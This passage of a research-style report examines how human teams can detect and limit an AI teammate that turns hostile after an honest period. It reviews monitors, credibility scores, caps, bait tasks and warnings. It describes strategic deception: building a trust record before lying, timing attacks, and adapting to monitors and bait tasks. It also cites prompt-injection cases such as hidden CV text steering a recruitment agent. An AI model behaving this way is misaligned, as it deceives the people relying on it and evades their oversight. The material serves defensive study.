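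The single-round test provides some reassurance that the tuned model didn't simply flag late rounds. The AI didn't attack in 115 of the 375 hostile-phase rounds, so a monitor that flagged every late round would catch every attack but raise false alarms in 115 of 365 rounds, or 32%. That is nearly twice the tuned model's rate, so the model must have used something besides lateness. The five- and ten-round tests contain no such check.

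Musaffar and colleagues also repeated the ten-round test without showing the models the difficulty levels or the points the students assigned. The points may be a useful cue late in the game, since students gave the AI's option fewer of them as the game went on. Without this information, o3 did worse, while the other three models improved and GPT-4o rose significantly above chance. Musaffar and colleagues suggest that explicit reasoning leads o3 to overfit to secondary details. But it may be that o3 made good use of the students' distrust, while the extra numbers made the task harder for the other models. With only 50 samples, some of the changes could also be due to chance.

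Testing the monitor on games in which the AI turns hostile at another time, or never, would show whether it responds to the AI's behaviour or to how far the game has progressed. The same is true of the network that predicts the students' points.

### Could a monitor use more than behaviour?

For teams made up only of language models, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Mole?*, combine monitoring with a series of questionnaires, based partly on an interrogation technique, to draw out an agent's hidden intentions before it does harm. A monitor couldn't question the trivia AI, because it only displayed an option, but could question many real assistants.

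*When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) instead examines activations, the numbers inside a model as it processes text. Its detector reached an F1 score of 0.94 when agents acted in step. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of hostile agents caught, and 1 is perfect. Detectors based on a map of who communicates with whom scored 0.22 lower. Examining activations requires access to the inside of the suspected model, which a team using a commercial assistant usually lacks. It might also miss an attack like the one in the trivia study, where a separate planning program chose the answers, if the language model only passed them on.

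### What would happen in a live team?

The monitors judged finished games, so their verdicts could not affect the students. In a live game, a warning would change how the students divide their points and what they write in the chat, and the chat is part of the monitor's evidence. If a false alarm makes them complain about an honest AI, the complaints could set off further alarms. A correct alarm also comes after some of the damage is done. With a threshold of three, the monitor needs about four hostile rounds to raise an alarm, and in the earlier example with the tally formula, 43% of the total damage occurred in the first five rounds. The team's response to the alarm determines how much of the remaining damage is prevented.

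Musaffar and colleagues concede that their method has no guarantee against an attacker that adapts to the monitor. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) derives a bound on the excess harm such an attacker can do before an alarm, but the bound is not zero.

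## Which changes to the team's own procedure would limit the damage?

A team can limit the damage without knowing whether its AI is hostile. It can cap the AI's influence, use a formula to set how much weight each member gets, test the AI on questions whose answers the team already knows, or train people to expect a bad teammate. Musaffar and colleagues leave defences to future work, and nobody seems to have tested any of these measures on several people working with a hostile AI. The closest evidence comes from people who each worked alone with a compromised assistant.

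| Defence | Evidence | Cost when the AI is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings and training | Experiment with people working alone | Possibly too little reliance on the AI; not measured |
| Credibility scores | Experiments with teams of language models | A judge for every answer, which can itself be wrong |
| Bait tasks | Simulation | Time spent on tasks with known answers |
| Multiplicative weights | Mathematical guarantee | Ignores what people know about the current question |
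| Ignoring outliers | Mathematical guarantee | Loses right answers that only the AI found |
| Cap on the AI's weight | Calculation | Less help from the best player |
| Replacing the AI after an attack | Calculation and simulation | Lost help while the team checks the new one |

### How much should the AI be allowed to count?

If no student may give the AI more than a share c, a three-person team loses at most 3c points each time the AI lies instead of answering correctly. A cap of 0.2 therefore limits the loss to 0.6 points, but it also limits the benefit of a correct answer to the same amount. The table below uses the earlier assumptions that each student is right 43% of the time, an honest AI 75% and a hostile one 31%, and that the students share the remaining weight equally.

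| AI's weight | Score per round, honest AI | Score per round, hostile AI | Most that one lie can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.39 | 1.25 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 1.48 | 1.22 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 1.15 | 1.2 |

Lowering the AI's weight from 0.4 to 0.2 reduces the team's score by 0.19 points in each honest round and raises it by 0.07 in each hostile one. Over the trivia game's ten honest and fifteen hostile rounds, the team would lose 1.9 points and gain 1.1 from the cap, so it would score slightly lower overall, even though the AI is hostile for most of the game.

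In general, an AI with weight w adds 0.96w points per round if it is honest and takes away 0.36w if it is hostile. If q is the chance that it is hostile, consulting it pays as long as

0.96(1 − q) > 0.36q

which holds until q reaches about 73%. The weight cancels out, so below that point every reduction in the AI's weight lowers the expected score. A cap is therefore a form of insurance. It makes sense for a team that would accept a slightly lower average to avoid a very bad result, but it doesn't raise the average unless the AI is probably hostile.

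The 73% break-even depends heavily on the assumptions. If the 260 recorded attacks leave out the rounds in which the whole team was wrong, the hostile AI was right only about 11% of the time, and the break-even falls to 50%. If discussion helps the students place 55% of their human points on correct answers, the break-even falls to 45%. If both changes apply, it falls to 31%. If each point lost to a hostile AI mattered ten times as much as a point gained from an honest one, as it might well for a medical team, the original 73% would become 21%.

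The limit of 3c is also guaranteed only if the AI's answer doesn't change how the students weigh one another. Suppose only student 1 is right and every student gives the AI 0.2. If the AI agrees with student 1, the others may believe her and all three students may give her 0.5, for a score of 2.1. If the AI sides with student 2 instead, each student may give student 1 only 0.2, for a score of 0.6. The lie would then lower the score by 1.5 points, two and a half times the limit of 0.6.

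To make the limit effective, the students could divide their points among themselves before they see the AI's answer, then give the AI a share no larger than the cap, taken from each student in proportion to their points. This would prevent a hostile AI from changing how much influence one student has relative to another, but the team would also lose an honest AI's help in recognising which student is right, which may be a large part of the AI's value.

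A cap also changes the attacker's incentives. In the earlier two-round calculation, telling the truth was worthwhile only if h(w_T − w_L) > 3w. An AI already at the cap has w = c and can't gain weight from a correct answer, so w_T is also c. Since h is at most 2 in a split round, the left side is at most 2c, while the right side is 3c. Lying at once is therefore always better over two rounds, although an AI with many more rounds to play could still benefit from protecting its weight. A low cap removes the reward for further good behaviour, so the AI may lie sooner, which would at least help the team notice the lies.

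### Can a formula set the weights?

The team could set the weights by multiplicative weights instead of leaving them to the students. This is the formula that Etesami and colleagues and Bayraktar and colleagues attacked in their models. All N members start with equal weight, and each error multiplies a member's weight by a factor written here as e^(−η) instead of ε, so a larger η means a harsher penalty.

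The attraction of this rule is a guarantee that holds against any opponent, including one that knows the weights and plans its lies accordingly. If the team's loss in a round is the share of weight on wrong answers, its total loss over T rounds exceeds the number of errors by the best single member by at most

(ln N)/η + ηT/8

The proof tracks the total weight before rescaling. This total shrinks whenever the team puts weight on wrong answers, but it can never fall below the best member's own weight. A team that loses a lot must therefore have had a best member who also lost a lot. The first term in the formula is the price of not knowing at the start who is best, and the second is the price of reacting to each result. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

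√(T ln N / 2)

For 25 rounds and four members, the best η is 0.67, so each error roughly halves a member's weight. The guarantee then allows the team to fall 4.2 correct answers behind its best member, which is too loose to be useful. If the members' answers were independent, the best of the four would get 13 or 14 right over the whole trivia game. The guarantee ensures only nine or ten, while equal weights would be expected to give 11. The guarantee becomes useful over many more rounds. Over 1,000 rounds, the permitted gap is 26 answers, or less than 3% of the total.

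The formula also gives a tighter limit on the attack that Bayraktar and colleagues studied. They kept the penalty fixed, so the second term grows every round, by 0.087 if the penalty halves the weight. In the earlier example, where the honest expert is wrong 25% of the time, the long-run loss therefore can't exceed 0.34 per round, which is below their general limit of 0.44.

In the trivia game, if every member had an average record, the rule would give the AI 74% of the weight when it turned hostile and 48% in the last round. The AI would finish the honest rounds with about three fewer errors than a student. A hostile AI is wrong 69% of the time and a student 57%, so the AI would make only 0.12 more errors per round, and its lead would take 27 rounds to disappear. Compared with equal weights, the rule would gain the team about 2.1 points in the honest rounds and lose it about 2.0 in the hostile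 ones.

A variant called fixed share addresses this weakness by redistributing a small part of the total weight equally among all members after every round. No member can then build up such a large lead. However, a member who has just been caught lying also gets some weight back.

With an honest AI, multiplicative weights would probably give the best player more influence than students do. But a student who happens to know the county towns of England should get most of the weight on a question about them, whatever her record, and the formula can't adjust for that. The method also works only if the team learns who was right soon after each decision.

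### Would ignoring outliers help?

A few faulty machines in a network of sensors or robots can similarly pull the network's shared estimate away from the truth. A simple remedy from research on resilient consensus is to discard the F highest and F lowest values and average the rest, where F is the largest number of hostile members the group needs to withstand. The result always lies within the range of the honest members' values.

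Suppose three people estimate a quantity at 10, 20 and 40, and an AI adds a fourth estimate. Without trimming, the AI could shift the average by any amount by naming an extreme number. With F = 1, the group drops the highest and lowest estimates and averages the other two, so the AI can raise the result no higher than 30 and lower it no further than 15.

Four members are too few for this to work well. Protecting against one hostile member means discarding half of the answers, compared with a tenth in a group of twenty, and protecting against two would mean discarding all of them. The guarantee is only that the result falls within the range of the honest answers, so it offers little when the honest members disagree widely or are all wrong.

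Multiple-choice answers can't be ranked from highest to lowest, but a team could apply the same idea by ignoring any option that only one member chose. This rule would usually not exclude the hostile AI's answer in the trivia study, because that AI copies a student who is wrong. A stricter rule would count the AI's answer only when at least two people had chosen it independently. In a team of three, those two are already a majority, so the AI could only reinforce the majority view.

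Even the milder rule substantially lowers the team's score when the AI is honest. In about 14% of rounds, an honest AI is the only member who is right. If it holds a weight of 0.4, discarding these correct answers lowers the team's score by 0.17 points per round, or a tenth. The team would recover some of this loss by also discarding the AI's lone mistakes.

### Do credibility scores work in teams of language models?

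Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, tested track-record weights on teams of language models. Each agent has a credibility score between 0 and 1, which determines how much its answer counts. After every question, the team receives a reward r between −1 and 1 for the quality of its joint answer, and the system estimates each agent's contribution to that answer. The new score is

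old score × (1 + η × contribution × r)

where η is again a learning rate. An agent that pushed the team towards a bad answer therefore loses credibility, while one that had no part in it keeps its score.

In the main experiments, two honest agents worked with three instructed to introduce subtle errors. Ebrahimi and colleagues write that credibility scores raised accuracy by 6 to 30 percentage points for every model and test, but their results include gains as large as 51 points and one loss of 7. On grade-school mathematics problems, simple majority voting did better than credibility scores. The researchers attribute this to errors in estimating who had contributed what.

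The trivia AI sends no messages, so the most relevant condition is the one in which the agents answered independently and the system only combined their answers. In that condition, using credibility weights instead of equal weights raised the share of fully correct answers by 3.6 points on the grade-school problems, 5.75 on harder mathematics and 2 on multiple-choice questions in mathematics and statistics. The gain was larger in the other conditions, but much of it may come from limiting persuasion, which the trivia team doesn't face.

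The quality of the scores depends on the judge that computes them. When a small Llama model replaced GPT-4o mini as the judge, one team's accuracy on the grade-school problems fell by 54%. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that a team with a much better judge might do better to give the judge the task. A trivia team wouldn't need a judge, because it sees the right answer after every round, but a team of doctors often would.

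These agents were hostile from the first question, so they had no good reputation to exploit. An early good reputation would matter under a scheme in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, a 2026 paper on networks of language models. The scheme sets each agent's weight to the square of its accuracy on warm-up questions and then freezes it. In the trivia game, a ten-question warm-up would cover exactly the rounds in which the AI was honest. The AI would get a weight of 0.75², or 0.56, and each student 0.43², or 0.18. After rescaling, the AI would hold half of the team's influence and keep it for all fifteen hostile rounds. Another version in the paper keeps updating the weights on a random 20% of later questions, but fifteen rounds would provide only about three updates.

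*DynaTrust* (2026) is designed to counter agents that turn hostile late. Like the trivia study's cognitive model, it represents trust with a Beta distribution, but trust rises slowly with good behaviour and collapses after a confirmed violation. This suits settings where honest agents almost never commit violations, such as leaking a password. A wrong trivia answer is much weaker evidence of hostility, because even the honest AI is wrong in a quarter of rounds.

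A harsh penalty can increase the AI's influence if it applies to everyone. In the tally formula with w_s = 1, raising w_f from 1 to 10 for all four members would increase the honest AI's long-run share of the weight from 37% to 52%, because the students make more errors and lose trust faster. If the harsher penalty applied only to the AI, its share would fall to about 15%, which would protect the team but waste most of an honest AI's help.

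*To trust or not to trust* (2025) argues that its system would expose even attackers that behave well at first. The system filters individual messages for malicious content and keeps a long-term record of each agent's violations. The filter would find nothing in the trivia AI's answers. The record would eventually show a change, but by then the attacker would have had several rounds to use its influence.

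### Can the team set a trap?

A team that rarely learns the right answer could mix in some tasks whose answers it already knows. In *DASH*, Wan, Yoon and colleagues (2025) propose such bait tasks for a surveillance team of ground robots, an AI that classifies their images and a human analyst. The robots photograph objects that the command centre has planted, the AI receives false detections, and the analyst receives images that others have already checked. If a member fails, the team reinstalls the robot's software, retrains the AI or replaces the analyst.

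The evidence comes from simulations, and Wan and colleagues report the main result inconsistently. Under the heaviest attack, a team with defences succeeds in about 80% of missions according to the abstract, 70% according to the results and 60% according to the conclusion. A team with no defences succeeds in roughly 10%. They report that the defences add 20% to 30% in running overhead.

A fairer comparison is with an otherwise identical team that repairs a member as soon as trust in it falls too low, without a bait task to confirm the suspicion. When members were most vulnerable, the team with bait completed over 80% of its missions and the team without it about 60%. The AI was compromised about 10% of the time with bait and 55% without. It is unclear why an extra check before each repair would leave fewer members compromised, but it may be partly because the analyst also faces regular tests,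 whatever the level of trust.

The trigger would be far too slow for the trivia game. Wan and colleagues issue a bait task when trust falls below 0.3, where trust is

(matches + 10) / (tasks + 10) × e^(−0.001t)

Matches are tasks in which the member agreed with the consensus, and t is time. If each task takes one unit of time and an AI matches the consensus in 8 of its first 10, it could then disagree with everyone 38 times in a row before its first test. The trivia attacker had only fifteen rounds, and it often sided with at least one student.

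Passing the bait task resets trust to 1, which an attacker can also exploit. An attacker with little influence gains most from telling the truth, so it may well pass and get all its influence back. An honest AI that is right 75% of the time would fail one bait task in four. A single bait task is therefore weak evidence of whether an AI is honest or hostile, and it would be safer to treat it as one more result in the AI's record.

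Issuing bait tasks at random, regardless of trust, would avoid the problem of the slow trigger. The tasks also have to resemble the situations in which the attacker lies. The trivia attacker goes along with a unanimous team, so a bait question that everyone answers correctly would reveal nothing. Bait adds no information in a game with immediate feedback, because the team learns the answer to every question within the round. Where feedback is missing, making one task in ten bait would take up a tenth of the team's working time, and the team would need 100 tasks to collect ten results.

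### Do warnings and training help?

Of these defences, only the warning has evidence from real people. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) built a platform called HAT-Lab and had 303 people each complete three everyday or professional tasks on it with an AI agent. The researchers had compromised every agent. For example, hidden text in one applicant's CV made a recruitment agent favour that applicant, and a corrupted tool made an AI travel agent add ten dollars to a competitor's fare.

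Each participant saw one of three types of warning. The experimenters later asked whether anything had seemed unusual and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

| Warning | Participants who noticed something |
|---|---|
| A disclaimer at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every response | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupts the work when the output is suspicious | 25.0% |

Three quarters of people reported nothing unusual even when an alert appeared at the right moment. A real alert would be less effective because it would depend on a monitor that misses some attacks and raises false alarms. Only 24% of the people who saw the disclaimer remembered it.

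The figures are less precise than they look. The method describes three groups of about 100 people, but the results list groups of 183, 60 and 60. If the second set of numbers is right, 12 people noticed something with the reminder and 15 with the alert, a difference that could easily be chance. Another table counts 85 people who perceived an attack, or 28% of the total, perhaps because each person had three chances to notice one. Every group received a warning, so the study's results can be used to compare warnings but not to measure how much any of them helped.

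Alerts worked best when people could easily check the agent's work. In the web-search task, 50% of people noticed something with an alert, compared with 9.8% with the disclaimer. In the travel task, where checking meant comparing fares, the alert raised the rate only from 7.9% to 15%. Trivia players can't look up the answer during a round, so an alert would probably do little to help them judge a particular answer, though it might persuade them to give the AI less weight in general. Extra time could also help where checking is possible. *Position* cites research in which more time to decide made people more accurate and more willing to accept an AI's suggestions, while people under tight deadlines tended simply to follow the AI.

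Some warnings backfired. Among participants who missed the attack, those who had seen reminders or alerts often ended up trusting the agent more. One said that the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety". These participants apparently took the warning as a sign that someone was looking after the system.

Li and colleagues also propose training people with simulated attacks. With reminders or alerts, over 90% of the participants who noticed an attack said they would be more cautious in future. This is weak evidence for training, because people who notice an attack may be more cautious to begin with, and nobody tested whether they caught the next one. Training would be easy to test with a trivia game. Some teams would play a practice game in which the AI turns hostile, learn afterwards what had happened, and then play a second game with either a hostile or an honest AI.

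Games with an honest AI would matter as much as games with a hostile one. Every agent in HAT-Lab was compromised, so we can't tell from that study whether warnings make people reject good advice. If training led students to halve an honest AI's weight from 0.4 to 0.2, they would lose 0.19 points per round, the same as with a cap.

### How should a team recover from an attack?

Once a team knows that its AI is hostile, replacing it helps much more than just removing it. In the earlier illustration with a weight of 0.4, switching the AI off recovers 0.14 points per round, while replacing it with a sound one recovers 0.53. A team that depends on its AI should therefore have a replacement ready. *DASH* simulates this with spare robots, AI agents and analysts that take over during repairs. The spare AI must not share the original's fault. If an attacker corrupted the data behind the original,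 a second copy of the same model would be just as dangerous.

People may also keep distrusting the AI after someone has repaired it. In Lu and colleagues' experiment with bird photographs, distrust made participants less accurate even after the attacks had stopped. Suppose an AI was right in 8 of 10 honest rounds and then in 5 of 15 hostile ones. With w_s = 1 and w_f = 2, the tally formula puts a student's trust at 0.36. If the repaired AI is right 75% of the time, her trust takes another 44 rounds to return to 0.5. If she starts a new record for the repaired system, her trust returns to 0.5 immediately.

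A new record is only safe if the repair worked, and good behaviour alone can't show that it did. The team could put the AI on probation by recording its answers for ten rounds without counting them. If the AI is honest and would otherwise have had a weight of 0.4, the team would lose 3.8 points by doing this. Probation would catch an AI that still makes many errors, but a strategic attacker would answer well until it ended. The team therefore needs to find out how the AI became hostile, for instance by checking its training data and the instructions it receives. Musaffar and colleagues suggest that an alarm from a monitor could prompt a more detailed audit of this kind.

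The attack may also have distorted the team's view of its human members, since the AI sided with some of them against others. Unlike many teams, the students answered every question before they saw the AI's choice, so their own records are free of its influence. Those records become more informative over time. With the accuracies of 55% and 31% used earlier, the chance that the weakest student has done at least as well as the strongest falls from about 20% after ten rounds to about 5% after 25. A team that writes down everyone's first answer can use those answers to decide whom to rely on while the AI is out of use.
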